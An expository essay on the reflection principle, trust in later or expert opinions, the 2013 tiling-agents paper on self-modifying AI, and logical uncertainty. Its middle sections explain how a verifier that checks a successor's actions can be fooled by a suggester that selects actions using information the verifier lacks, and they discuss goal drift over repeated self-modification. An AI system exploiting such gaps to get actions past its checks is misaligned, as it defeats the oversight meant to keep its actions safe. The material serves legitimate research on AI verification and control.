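Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted conclusion false and examines what the proof assumes. For instance, it assumes that looking does not affect the events that determine whether an act succeeds. This assumption would fail if catching Tweety for inspection injured its wing. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends the result to agents that use Richard Jeffrey's rule to update on uncertain evidence.

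The agent must also handle the evidence correctly. Suppose the swimmers include five flying ducks instead of one. A fifth of the 25 swimmers then fly, so leaving the roof off has an expected cost of 20 for a swimmer, and an agent that conditions will build the roof whatever it learns. An agent that treats every swimmer as a penguin will leave the roof off for all 25, at an overall expected cost of 0.5 + 9.75 = 10.25. If it can foresee this mistake, it should refuse the evidence. Whether an agent should welcome a later change of mind therefore depends on how much it trusts its later self to handle the evidence correctly.

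### The reflection principle

Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule for this kind of trust in his 1984 article "Belief and the Will". The reflection principle requires that

P(G given that my later probability for G will be p) = p.

The reflection principle follows if the agent has a list of possible findings, exactly one of which is true, and is certain that it will learn the true one and condition on it. If B is the true finding, the agent's later probability for G will be P(G given B). Supposing that this probability will be p leaves only the findings for which P(G given B) = p. Since G has probability p given each of these findings, it has probability p given that one of them is true.

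For example, suppose the 1,000 birds live in three aviaries. In the first, 90 of 100 birds can fly, in the second 270 of 300, and in the third 590 of 600. The agent will soon learn which aviary Tweety comes from. Its later probability that Tweety flies will be 0.9 if Tweety comes from the first or second aviary, and about 0.983 if Tweety comes from the third. If the agent supposes that its later probability will be 0.9, then Tweety is one of the 400 birds in the first two aviaries. Of these, 360 can fly, so the agent's current probability given that supposition is also 0.9.

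An agent that obeys the principle also satisfies conservation of expected evidence, but the converse does not hold. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two equally likely possibilities, a and b, and another party who will assign a probability of only 0.2 to whichever is true. The agent's expectation of that party's probability for a is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, the same as the agent's own probability. But if the other party assigns 0.8 to a, then a is certainly false. If the other party were the agent's later self, the agent would satisfy conservation of expected evidence even though its later beliefs would always favour the wrong answer.

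Van Fraassen originally defended the principle by arguing that anyone who violates it will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Suppose an agent thinks there is an even chance that its later probability for G will be 0.9, but its current probability for G, given that this happens, is only 0.5. The agent sells a bookmaker a ticket for 0.5 that pays 1 if G is true, and the sale is cancelled unless the agent's later probability is 0.9. If it is, the agent then buys an identical ticket from the bookmaker for 0.9. The payouts cancel, so the agent is down 0.4. At the start, the bookmaker also sells the agent a ticket for 0.2 that pays 0.4 if the later probability is 0.9. The agent therefore loses 0.2 whether or not its later probability is 0.9, although each bet looked fair when the agent accepted it.

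### Forgetting, drugs and lost time

Philosophers soon found cases in which obeying the principle would be absurd. In William Talbott's 1991 example, a diner is eating spaghetti and expects to forget the meal. Later, the diner will remember only that they have spaghetti on 10 per cent of evenings, and will assign a probability of 0.1 to having had it that evening. Under the principle, they should assign 0.1 now, while still eating it. In *Clever bookies and coherent beliefs*, Christensen (1991) imagines a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99 per cent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who is about to take the drug should not become confident of this beforehand.

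In a 2003 example by Frank Arntzenius, monks toss a fair coin to decide whether a traveller goes to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If the traveller goes by sea, the monks will replace the memories of that journey with memories of the mountains. A traveller on the mountain path is certain of the route, but on arrival will assign it a probability of only 1/2, because either journey would leave the same memories. The traveller loses this certainty even though nobody has tampered with their memory.

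In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs (2009) proves a qualified version of the principle and uses it to explain the failures. This version applies to an agent that is certain that it will update by conditioning and that whatever it then takes as evidence will be true. Talbott's diner and Arntzenius's traveller expect to violate the first condition, because their later probabilities will differ from those they now assign given the total evidence they will then have. LSQ violates the first condition if it makes people more confident than their evidence warrants, and the second if it makes them accept false evidence.

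When the conditions fail, Briggs subtracts a correction. Supposing that its later probability will be p, the agent should now assign p − D, where D is the average amount by which p would exceed the probability that the later evidence supports. In one version of the LSQ case, only a voice from heaven could justify the agent's 0.99 belief that it can fly, and any other evidence supports 0.001. If the voice has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and taking the drug, independently, 1 in 10, then D is about 0.988. Supposing that its later belief will be 0.99, the agent's present belief should therefore be only about 0.002. If the drug is as unlikely as the voice, D is about 0.49 and the present belief should be about 0.5.

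The correction follows from the laws of probability alone. But to calculate D, an agent must already know what each possible body of evidence supports, which is much of the work it might have hoped to leave to its later self. D is also zero when errors cancel out on average, so an agent may satisfy the principle merely because it doesn't know in which direction its later self will err.

Briggs applies the principle without correction to one of the supposed counterexamples, which Luc Bovens published in 1995. A scientist at a small university believes she has made a discovery, but knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, with good reason. Briggs holds that if the scientist expects true evidence and a sound response to it, she should lower her confidence now. This seems right, and it gives one answer to whether an agent should mind losing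 a conclusion. An agent that expects, on balance, to become less confident for good reasons is already too confident, but the mere possibility of losing a conclusion is no cause for concern.

The LSQ example suggests that the agent loses money to the bookmaker because of the bets it will accept after taking the drug, not because of any confusion beforehand. Briggs therefore classes a violation of reflection as self-doubt, a suspicion that one will later update badly, and not as incoherence. Such self-doubt can be entirely reasonable. Rescorla (2016), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, reports that other philosophers find the principle so implausible that they reject all arguments from bets made at different times, including the standard argument for conditioning.

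Van Fraassen (1995) remarks that many of these examples resemble the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens' song would disturb his judgement. In reply, van Fraassen generalises the principle without relying on bets. *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* states the general version as a requirement that an agent's present belief lie within the range of beliefs it might hold at a given later time. The paper shows that this holds for agents that always know what time it is and forget nothing.

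Losing track of time can be enough to violate the reflection principle, as another of Arntzenius's cases shows. At six in the evening, a prisoner without a clock learns that a guard has tossed a fair coin and will switch off the cell light at midnight if it landed heads. At half past eleven the light will still be on. Suppose that by then, before taking the light into account, the prisoner will think it equally likely that midnight has or hasn't passed. If the coin landed heads, the light would be on only before midnight, but if it landed tails, the light would be on either way. The prisoner will therefore assign heads a probability of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.5), or 1/3. The prisoner can foresee this at six, but should still assign heads 1/2 at that time.

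Schwarz (2025) argues in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* that after such a loss, an agent should keep beliefs that its earlier evidence supported, even if its later evidence no longer supports them, because dropping them would predictably make its beliefs less accurate. This gives a bounded agent that has stored its conclusions but lost the calculations a reason to keep those conclusions. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, adds a backward-looking principle for forgetting and other unfavourable changes.

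### Facts the later agent lacks

A new fact can undermine an agent's trust in a later belief without affecting the belief itself, so this trust is also nonmonotonic. Suppose that 100 of the birds in the three aviaries wear red rings. Of these, 80 come from the third aviary, and all of them fly. The other 20 come from the first two aviaries, and 15 of them fly. A red ring alone is no evidence about whether a bird flies, because 95 of the 100 ringed birds fly, the same proportion as in the whole reserve.

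The agent will learn only which aviary Tweety comes from. As before, its probability that Tweety flies, given that its later probability will be 0.9, is 0.9. Now it notices a red ring on Tweety's leg, and it knows that it will have forgotten the ring by the time it hears about the aviary. Given that its later probability will be 0.9, Tweety must be one of the 20 ringed birds from the first two aviaries, so the agent should now assign 15/20, or 0.75. In symbols, P(G given later p) = p, but P(G given later p and E) is not equal to p. The ring defeats the agent's trust in its later self, but not its belief that Tweety flies.

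Talbott's and Arntzenius's cases have the same structure. Before dinner, the diner can accept the later probability of 0.1, because spaghetti is still only 10 per cent likely. Before the monks toss the coin, the traveller's present and later probabilities are both 1/2. The later probability stops being trustworthy only when the diner sees the plate or the traveller sees the mountains, because the later self will lack these facts. If the later self kept such a fact, its probability would take the fact into account and the derivation of reflection would apply again. The derivation also applies, for that one claim, if the fact makes no difference once the later probability is known. However, the ring example shows that an agent cannot establish this by checking the fact against the claim alone.

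The same holds between two agents. If an agent knows something its successor does not, it must pass that information on or correct for it before relying on the successor's probabilities.

### Total Trust

Sometimes the other party lacks a fact about its own opinions. Dorst and colleagues call the party whose opinions an agent might adopt an expert, which can be a person, the agent's later self or a body of evidence. An expert is modest if it is not certain what the expert's opinions are, even though they are its own. Suppose again that a and b are equally likely to the agent. If a is true, the expert assigns 0.9 to a, and if b is true, it assigns 0.8 to b. When a is true, the expert therefore gives b a probability of 0.1, and so gives the same probability to the expert having opinions other than the ones it actually has.

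If the agent learns that the expert assigns 0.9 to a, it can infer that a is true, so it should assign a probability of 1 to a, but the reflection principle requires 0.9. Under an earlier repair, the agent adopts the opinion the expert would have after learning its own opinions. This gives the right answer here, but the repair also accepts the party that always assigns 0.2 to the truth, because that party would also become certain of the truth if it learned its own opinions.

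Dorst and colleagues replace the equation with an inequality. For every quantity X, such as the profit from a bet, and every number t, the principle they call Total Trust requires that

my estimate of X, given that the expert's estimate of X is at least t, is at least t.

An estimate here is a probability-weighted average. Applied to −X, the principle also implies that the agent's estimate of X is at most t, given that the expert's is at most t. The modest expert satisfies the principle. The agent assigns probability 1 to a given that the expert assigns it at least 0.9, and probability 0 given that the expert assigns it at most 0.2.

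The two halves of the principle do not combine into reflection, and Dorst and colleagues say this is because probabilistic support is nonmonotonic. In the example, supposing that the expert's probability for a is at most 0.9 excludes nothing, so the agent's probability for a is 0.5, which is within the limit. If the agent instead supposes that the expert's probability is at least 0.9, the agent's probability is 1. If the agent supposes both, the expert's probability must be exactly 0.9, but the agent's is still 1, not the 0.9 that reflection requires.

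The main theorem is that an agent totally trusts an expert exactly when, for every decision, it expects to do at least as well by letting the expert choose as by choosing for itself. To see why for two options, let X be the amount by which the second would turn out better than the first. The expert picks the second when its estimate of X is positive. By Total Trust, the agent expects the second to be at least as good given that the estimate is positive, so an agent that would have picked the first loses nothing, in expectation, by letting the expert switch. The same reasoning applies to an agent that would have picked the second.

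Conversely, suppose Total Trust fails, and the agent's estimate of X is 3 given that the expert's estimate is at least 5. The agent should not let the expert choose between X and a fixed payment of just under 5, because the expert will choose X in exactly the cases where the agent thinks X is worth only 3. If the party that always assigns 0.2 to the truth must place a bet of 1 at even odds on a or b, it always loses 1, whereas the agent expects to break even by betting for itself.

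The principle has to cover quantities as well as claims. Dorst had earlier proposed a version restricted to the probabilities of claims, including conditional probabilities, and conjectured that it was equivalent to letting the expert decide. A counterexample with three possibilities refutes the conjecture. The agent assigns them probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, and a bet pays 29, −3 and −13 respectively. Whichever possibility is true, the expert expects a profit of at least 0.3 and takes the bet. The agent satisfies Dorst's earlier principle but expects a loss of 0.26, so it would rather decide for itself.

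Total Trust does not require the agent to match the expert's numbers. *local trust*, a post on LessWrong, discusses a forecaster, Alice, who is overconfident when she says 75 per cent but is still worth delegating to. In an invented example, she says 10, 75 or 80 per cent equally often, and it then rains on 0, 70 and 95 per cent of days. A ticket that costs 72 pays 100 if it rains. Alice buys it whenever she says 75 or 80, for an average profit of (−2 + 23)/3 = 7 a day. Without her forecast, the agent would put the chance of rain at 55 per cent and never buy. It would do better still if it could hear her forecast first and refuse the ticket at 75, but if it must choose beforehand, delegating is better than deciding alone.

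Dorst and colleagues also prove that an agent totally trusts an expert about a quantity exactly when it expects the expert's estimate to be more accurate than its own, or no less accurate if the two are sure to agree. The agent must expect this on every measure of accuracy by which each agent expects its own estimate to do best. A single measure is not enough. They describe an agent that expects another party to be more accurate about every claim, by a standard measure based on squared errors, but should not trust it. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) looks for a similar result for measures that sum inaccuracy over all quantities.

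### What these results assume about logic

All these results assume that the agent already knows every logical and mathematical truth. Dorst and colleagues represent a claim as a set of possible worlds, so a theorem, which holds in all of them, has a probability of 1 from the start. Briggs also requires a probability of 1 for every necessary truth. The derivation of reflection therefore does not cover an agent that changes its mind when it works out that 637, the number on Tweety's ring, is a multiple of 49.

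An agent could try treating a calculation as an observation whose result it does not yet know. A theorem in *Superconditioning* (2024) states when this is possible in principle. A change from present probabilities to one of several later sets can be represented as conditioning in a larger space of possibilities if and only if it satisfies a generalised form of reflection. Under this form, the present probabilities are a weighted average of the later ones. The calculation about Tweety's ring can meet this condition. Before dividing 637 by 49, the agent can assign a 2 per cent chance to the division coming out exactly, because 2 per cent of the birds are penguins. Its present probability of 0.95 is then the correct weighted average of the possible later values, 0 and 0.969.

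However, the theorem assumes the average without giving a method for achieving it. The agent can take the weights for a single division from a count of birds, but for a long series of calculations whose results constrain one another, it would need to choose the weights before it knows the constraints.

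## The 2013 tiling-agents paper: a successor whose expected utility misleads

An agent that builds a successor has to trust decisions that the successor has not yet made. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff ask when an agent can have this trust. They say agents tile if each would approve a successor with similar reasoning, decision-making and goals, so that the pattern repeats across generations. Most of the paper concerns agents that act only on proofs. Its central argument fails for agents that act on probabilities, because probabilistic reasoning is nonmonotonic.

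### Approving a successor without predicting it

The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, could not have predicted its moves, or they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. They expected it to play well because they knew how it chose its moves. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's Vingean principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is that a parent agent must likewise be able to approve a successor by general reasoning about how it chooses, without working out which actions it will take. A parent that could work out every action in advance would have little reason to build the successor.

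A companion requirement, the naturalistic principle, is that the parent must judge self-modification, including building a successor, by the same rule it applies to its other actions.

One design that seems to suit such a parent splits the successor into a suggester, which searches for promising actions, and a verifier, which checks each proposal and blocks any that fail. The search may use methods the parent doesn't understand, so the parent doesn't trust the suggester. It needs to understand only the verifier, which can be much simpler, just as checking a completed sudoku is much easier than solving one.

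This works if the verifier accepts an action only when it can prove that the action will achieve the goal. Suppose the goal is that no bird escapes from the reserve, and the suggester proposes closing a roof. The verifier proves from the facts it has that closing the roof will keep the birds in. The suggester may also know that a storm is coming. If the proof is correct and its premises are true, the storm makes no difference, because deduction is monotonic. If the storm could tear the roof off, the verifier could not have correctly proved from true premises that the birds would stay in. A bad suggester can waste time or propose the most expensive action that works, but it cannot make the verifier accept an action that fails.

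The parent can therefore reason about all the successor's actions at once, without considering any particular one. The successor takes an action only if its verifier has proved that the action achieves the goal, and what the verifier proves is true. So any action the successor takes will achieve the goal.

The second step of this argument runs into what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the Löbian obstacle. Martin Löb published a theorem in 1955 showing that a consistent system such as Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the natural numbers) can prove "if S is provable in this system, then S is true" only if it can already prove S. A parent therefore cannot show in general that a successor using the same system proves only truths. It can show this for a successor using a weaker system, but then each generation must use a weaker system than the last. The paper offers partial ways around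 the obstacle, and *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) describes environments in which certain proof-based agents can tile.

According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs, but he did not show that such agents tile. Later theorems are attempts to show this. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had found a different problem, which remains even if the parent trusts every calculation the verifier makes.

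### The coin

Suppose no action is certain to achieve the goal, so the verifier accepts any action with an expected utility above $20. One action pays $50 if a fair coin has landed heads and $10 if it has landed tails. The verifier has not seen the coin, so it calculates an expected utility of 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 10 = $30 and is ready to accept. (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff print $25, but their payoffs give $30. Both are above $20, so their argument is unaffected.) The suggester has seen the coin and proposes the action only when the coin has landed tails. The successor therefore gets $10 every time it takes the action.

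The verifier correctly calculates an expected utility of $30 given only that the coin is fair. But given that the suggester has proposed the action, the expected utility is $10. The proposal is a defeater, and it is present whenever the verifier's answer matters. The parent can still show that the successor acts only when its verifier has calculated an expected utility above $20, but it cannot infer that the successor will get more than $20 on average when it acts.

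A used-car buyer faces a similar problem. The average car of a given model and age may be worth the asking price, but the owner knows how this one runs, and owners are more eager to sell bad cars.

The suggester need not be so extreme. Suppose it always proposes the action on tails, and on heads it proposes it with probability h. In 200 tosses with 100 of each result, it makes 100h proposals that pay $50 and 100 that pay $10. The average payoff from a proposal is therefore

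(50h + 10)/(h + 1).

This exceeds $20 only when h is greater than 1/3. The average is about $16.67 at h = 1/5 and $23.33 at h = 1/2, and it reaches the verifier's $30 only at h = 1, when the suggester ignores the coin. If the successor gets $20 for doing nothing, its average over all tosses is 15 + 15h dollars. With the worst suggester (h = 0) this is $15, which is $5 a toss less than the successor would get without the action, even though the action looks $10 better than doing nothing.

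Forcing the suggester to propose something every time, so that it can't stay silent on heads, helps the successor if there is only one action but does little if there are many. Suppose there are ten, each with the same payoffs and its own fair coin. A suggester that has seen all ten coins can propose an action whose coin landed tails unless all ten landed heads, which happens once in 1,024 times, so the average payoff is about $10.04. A suggester that looks for heads achieves about $49.96, and one that picks at random achieves $30. The verifier calculates $30 for every proposal from all three.

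A stricter standard may not help much either if the suggester has many options. Suppose each action is 99 per cent likely to be harmless, independently of the others. Among 100 such actions, the chance that at least one is harmful is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Among 1,000, it is over 99.99 per cent. A suggester that can recognise a harmful action will almost always have one to propose, and the verifier will rate it 99 per cent safe. A suggester that isn't malicious will propose harmful actions just as reliably if it ranks actions by a faulty measure on which harmful ones happen to score well.

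### Conditioning on the proposal

An obvious objection is that the verifier is careless. A successor that decides by expected utility should use everything it knows, including which action it is about to take. If it also knows that it takes this action only on tails, it should expect $10 and refuse.

Strictly, the verifier should condition on the suggester's proposal, not on taking the action. A verifier that refuses the action whenever the suggester proposes it will never take it, and conditional probability is undefined for an event with probability zero. The proposal still has probability 1/2, so the verifier can condition on it.

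The objection is right about what an ideal reasoner would do, as it was for the agent whose informant mentioned only signs that Tweety cannot fly. But to condition on the proposal, the verifier needs a value for h, which is a property of the suggester. If it knows nothing about the suggester and considers all values of h from 0 to 1 equally likely, its expected payoff given a proposal is 35/1.5, about $23.33. It therefore accepts the action, and if h is really 0, it gets $10 each time.

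In the proof-based design, the parent could ignore how the suggester worked, but now it has to know what the suggester has observed and how it chooses. It also has to know that its successor's verifier models both accurately. The suggester may be the most capable part of the successor and the hardest to predict, which was the reason for having a separate verifier.

The parent could try to prove that the successor conditions correctly on everything, including its own proposals. In the discussion under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the forum post that announced the paper, Yudkowsky wrote that he could imagine proofs about a successor that tries to maximise utility relative to lawfully updated beliefs. His difficulty was extending this to beliefs that are updated only approximately. Ideal conditioning would resolve the coin case, but no bounded agent conditions ideally, and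 a small omission, such as leaving out the fact that the suggester made a proposal, is enough to turn an expectation of $10 into one of $30.

### Observing everything relevant

As a stopgap, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff require an agent to observe every variable correlated with utility. In the coin case, the verifier must then look at the coin, and when it sees tails it expects $10 and refuses. Some uncertainty can remain, such as when the payoff depends on a coin that nobody will toss until later. The suggester knows no more about that coin than the verifier does, so its choice of action carries no information about the result. Learning that the suggester proposed the action then doesn't change the expected utility the verifier calculates, and the parent can rely on that calculation.

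According to the abstract, the paper's extension to probabilistic environments is "very crude", and finding a basic decision criterion for self-modifying probabilistic agents remains an open problem. Yudkowsky wrote in the discussion that the paper does not even partially solve the problem of tiling probabilistic agents.

The rule's most obvious defect is that it requires too much observation. Agents use probabilities largely because they have to act before they have seen everything relevant, which this rule forbids. If a successor had to examine every variable relevant to the price of wheat before buying any, it would never buy wheat. The rule also assumes that the agent has a complete list of the relevant variables. The suggester regains its advantage if it discovers a variable missing from that list.

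Even with a complete list, testing each variable separately for correlation with utility is not enough. Suppose an action pays $50 if two fair coins match and $10 if they don't. Learning how one coin landed leaves the expected utility at $30, so neither coin alone is correlated with the payoff. But a suggester that has seen both coins can choose to propose the action only when they differ, so that it always pays $10. The successor must therefore observe every set of variables that is jointly informative, and the number of possible sets doubles with each variable added.

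Observation also doesn't help if the suggester's advantage comes from computing power. Suppose the action pays $50 if some very distant digit of π is even and $10 if it is odd. The suggester and the verifier both have the definition of π, so there is nothing left to observe. A suggester that has computed the digit can still propose the action only when the digit is odd, while a verifier that hasn't computed it assigns even and odd equal probability and accepts. To block this, the verifier would have to repeat all the suggester's relevant calculations, and the parent would lose the advantage of having a verifier simpler than the search it checks.

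### What the parent would need

The parent can do without full observation if it has a reason to accept the successor's expectations. Let U be utility, and suppose the successor takes an action from which it expects x. The parent would want

E(U given that the successor takes the action and expects x from it) = x,

where E is the parent's own expectation. This is the reflection principle applied to the utility of an action instead of the probability of a claim. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff conjecture a trust formula of this general kind, numbered 7.22 in their paper, but they leave open how to build an agent that could rely on it.

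In the coin case the successor's x is 30, while the parent's expectation, if it knows how the suggester behaves, is (50h + 10)/(h + 1), which equals 30 only if h is 1. But the parent can approve the successor for this one decision without equality. At h = 1/2, the parent expects $23.33 when the successor expects $30, so the successor is too optimistic, but its action is still better than doing nothing for $20. An inequality like the one in Total Trust would be enough here: supposing that the successor expects more than $20, the parent should also expect more than $20. That holds whenever h is above 1/3. But if the successor later had to choose between the same action and a certain $25, it would choose the action, while the parent, still expecting $23.33 from it, would prefer the $25. The parent cannot foresee all the choices its successor will face, so it needs to be able to trust the successor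 at many thresholds besides $20.

The equation holds for an ideal successor, one that knows everything the parent knows, takes the suggester's behaviour into account and conditions correctly. Any successor the parent can actually build will fall short of that ideal, and the equation gives the parent no way to recognise one that is still good enough.

The $20 threshold causes a separate difficulty, which Yudkowsky lists among the open problems. A bounded agent cannot examine all possible actions and take the best, so it may settle for any action that clears a fixed bar. Yudkowsky considers this approach, called satisficing, too weak. A successor that always finds an action worth $21 passes the test, even if it could have found one worth $1,000 with slightly more effort. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a self-improving program, instead replaces its own code when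 it can prove that switching has a higher expected utility than continuing unchanged. Yudkowsky regards this criterion as underspecified. Comparing expected utilities also leaves the coin case unsolved, since the verifier would prefer $30 to $20.

### Would real agents meet the problem?

When Yudkowsky posted a draft of the paper on LessWrong in June 2013, several readers doubted that any real machine would run into the problems it described. Most of them had the Löbian obstacle in mind, but some of their objections also bear on the coin case.

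Wei Dai thought the fault lay in making decisions purely by proof, and had little to do with self-modification. As he understood it, such an agent cannot even decide against destroying itself. It may one day have the option of blowing up the Earth, and since it cannot prove its own proof system consistent, it cannot prove that it won't then "prove" that blowing up the Earth is best. It therefore cannot prove that surviving is better than doing nothing ever again. Paul Christiano, who had worked on the problem with the authors, used a similar case of an agent offered $10 to kill itself. He accepted that real agents would probably not use logic so naively, but replied that moving to probabilities only weakens the impossibility proofs, and that nobody had proved that a probabilistic agent could reason about itself in the way required.

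The coin case supports Christiano here. It involves no theorem about provability, and it affects an agent because the agent uses probabilities. Replacing proofs with expected utilities therefore moves an agent away from the problem with provability and towards the problem in the coin case.

Nick Beckstead asked for plausible examples of self-modifications that would go wrong, and for reasons to think that developers wouldn't solve the problem anyway while building a working machine. He pointed out that evolution had produced humans, who seem able to change themselves without being stopped by Löb's theorem. Christiano answered that one could have made the same argument against formalising mathematical reasoning, since people reasoned well before anyone had a formal logic. Beckstead replied that either nobody would need such work or ordinary AI research would produce it, though he was not calling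 it useless.

Benja Fallenstein, another defender of the work, drew a different conclusion from evolution. Humans have to predict their own later behaviour, but they never needed to evolve the ability to do so with extreme reliability over a very long series of changes to their own minds. Fallenstein thought that a machine built to the human standard might be capable enough to solve the problem for itself, but that by then its goals might no longer be the ones its designers intended.

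Yudkowsky based his case for proof-like methods on the length of that series. Suppose an AI modifies itself a billion times, and each modification has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 63 per cent. Testing each new version on sample problems could hardly establish that the risk per step was even that low. Theorems avoid this accumulation because, if the axioms are true, every theorem proved from them is true, however many theorems there are. Jonah Sinick, one of the sceptics, objected that the risk need not be the same at every step. If it were 0.01 for the first modification and fell tenfold with each one after that, the total would stay below 2 per cent. This is correct, but for the risks to fall so fast, each version has to be much better than the last at judging its own changes, and someone would still have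 to explain why that should happen.

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in machine learning, proposed using martingales. The same kind of process is behind the guarantee that a belief of 0.99 has at most a 2 per cent chance of ever falling to 0.5. Fallenstein explained how this might work. Let X be a measure of the AI's condition between 0 and 1, where 0 is a disaster from which it cannot recover. If the expected value of X never falls from one step to the next, the probability of avoiding disaster for ever is at least the current value of X. An AI that starts at 0.99 would then have at most a 1 per cent chance of disaster, even over a billion modifications that each carried some risk.

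Fallenstein thought this mostly restated the goal, because it did not explain how to keep the expected value of X from falling. Steinhardt answered that the restatement was useful because it suggested methods, such as allowing a risk only when the agent expects to learn enough from it to reduce later risks. Yudkowsky asked where the statistical guarantees would come from, since test results from one setting may not carry over to the next. Steinhardt pointed out that some statistical tests do not require the cases to be independent and alike.

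The coin case shows that this approach's guarantee also requires an expected value that takes in all the information available at each step, including the fact that something selected this particular modification for approval. Suppose a verifier checks every proposed change and finds that the expected value of X will not fall. If it ignores how the suggester chose the change, it makes the same mistake as the verifier that calculated $30, and the true expectation may fall at every step. The bound on the total risk then fails, even though the verifier did every assigned calculation correctly.

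Sinick's main objection was broader. He thought work on any one AI design was very unlikely to matter, because there might be something like 10¹⁰ equally plausible designs. He expected that the first general AI would probably consist of many interacting modules and have no mathematically defined utility function, and he thought it would be better to wait until the likely design became clearer. Yudkowsky replied that by this standard no AI research of the previous 60 years could have achieved anything, since every program is different. He argued that the ideas behind the programs carry over. He agreed that the paper's agents were very far from any realistic AI, but compared them to a theoretical player that wins at chess given unlimited computing power. Such a player is a long way from Deep Blue, he argued, but someone who cannot describe it does not understand chess well enough to build a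 player with limited computing power. He also considered it progress to be able to state exactly why separating the verifier from the suggester fails for agents that maximise expected utility.

Steinhardt took a position in between. He found MIRI's general picture of AI mostly reasonable, but thought it treated self-modification too much as a separate topic, because any program that learns is already modifying itself. He doubted that an AI would need to prove its modifications safe, or would be able to, and expected researchers to solve most of these problems as a by-product of more fundamental work. He still thought it reasonable for MIRI to pursue its own approach, given how uncertain everyone was.

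The sceptics had a stronger case about proofs than about the coin. The paper gives little reason to expect that practical AI systems will act on formal proofs, and Yudkowsky suggested only that something like mathematical reasoning might suit certain kinds of self-modification at some stages of an AI's development. But the coin case requires only that one part of a system selects options using information or calculations that another part lacks, and that the second part judges each option as if nothing had selected it. Sinick's machine of many interacting modules could meet both conditions without a utility function. The harm would depend on how far the selection works against the system's goals. In the coin example, what matters is whether h is above or below 1/3, and neither side in 2013 had evidence about which to expect.

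## Probabilities for unproved mathematics, 1967 to 2016

An agent can also lose a probable conclusion just by thinking longer, as when it works out that the 637 on Tweety's ring is a multiple of 49. Until then it is logically uncertain, meaning that what it knows determines the answer but it has not worked the answer out. In a 2015 MIRI report, *Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty*, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein illustrate this with a box that takes in a ball and drops it out of one of two chutes. Someone who has the full plans of the machine inside the box, but no time to trace the ball's path through it, is logically uncertain, whereas someone who doesn't know which machine is inside is uncertain about the world.

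### Why a coherent agent learns nothing from a proof

Standard probability theory does not allow for logical uncertainty. One of its laws is that a claim cannot be more probable than anything it implies. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, apply this law to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it is a mathematical truth and follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2, so an agent that obeys the law must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Similarly, an agent whose probabilities are coherent with Peano arithmetic (PA) gives every theorem of PA a probability of 1. Conditioning on a claim that already has probability 1 changes nothing, so this agent learns nothing from a proof.

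The usual argument from bets requires the same omniscience. Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.1 to the digit being a 7 and sells a ticket for 0.1 that pays 1 if it is. A bookmaker who has computed the digit and found a 7 can buy the ticket and is certain to win 0.9. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with observing that a bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the agent lacks to guarantee a win.

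A reviewer for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, objected that only coherent distributions have to assign probability 1 to provable statements and 0 to refutable ones. An agent could avoid this requirement by ignoring logic altogether. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agrees that one can write down a distribution in which "φ" and "not-φ" are unrelated variables, but they would be mere labels, and the distribution would not help anyone reason about logic. A useful theory has to relax coherence while keeping part of it.

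Full coherence with PA is also beyond any computer, however long it runs. Suppose a program could compute such probabilities to any accuracy. We could then go through all arithmetical statements one by one and accept each statement or its negation. At least one of the two must have positive probability together with everything accepted so far, and we would eventually find one that does by computing both probabilities accurately enough. Anything that PA refutes has probability 0, so our choices would never conflict with PA. This procedure would decide every arithmetical statement consistently with PA, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, conclude that we must choose between probabilities that nobody can compute and probabilities that conflict with the theory.

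### Early models

In 1967 Leonard Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian theory, complained that a person who had to bet on a remote digit of π would need to compute the digit to comply with the theory. The same year, Ian Hacking proposed tying the laws of probability to what a person knows rather than to what is logically true. Hacking's agent may assign 0.1 to the digit being a 7 until it has worked the digit out, but his relaxed laws would equally allow 0.6. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, relaxing the laws until someone has proved an implication leaves open which probability the agent should assign before then.

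Daniel Garber's 1983 paper addressed the puzzle of how a fact that is already known can support a new theory. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. When Einstein derived the shift from general relativity in 1915, this seemed to be strong evidence for his theory. But the shift already had a probability of about 1, so conditioning on it could hardly change the theory's probability. Garber answered that Einstein had learned a different fact, that the theory entails the shift. In Garber's model, the agent knows the logic of "and", "or" and "not", but treats "theory T entails evidence E" as a further claim that it can be uncertain about. For example, suppose T is true in 40 of 100 equally likely cases, "T entails E" is true in 30, and both are true in 24. Learning that T entails E then raises the probability of T from 0.4 to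 24/30, or 0.8. This shows that a proof can support a theory, but the agent still needs a way to arrive at the 24. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, Eells later exposed flaws in both Garber's arguments and Hacking's solution.

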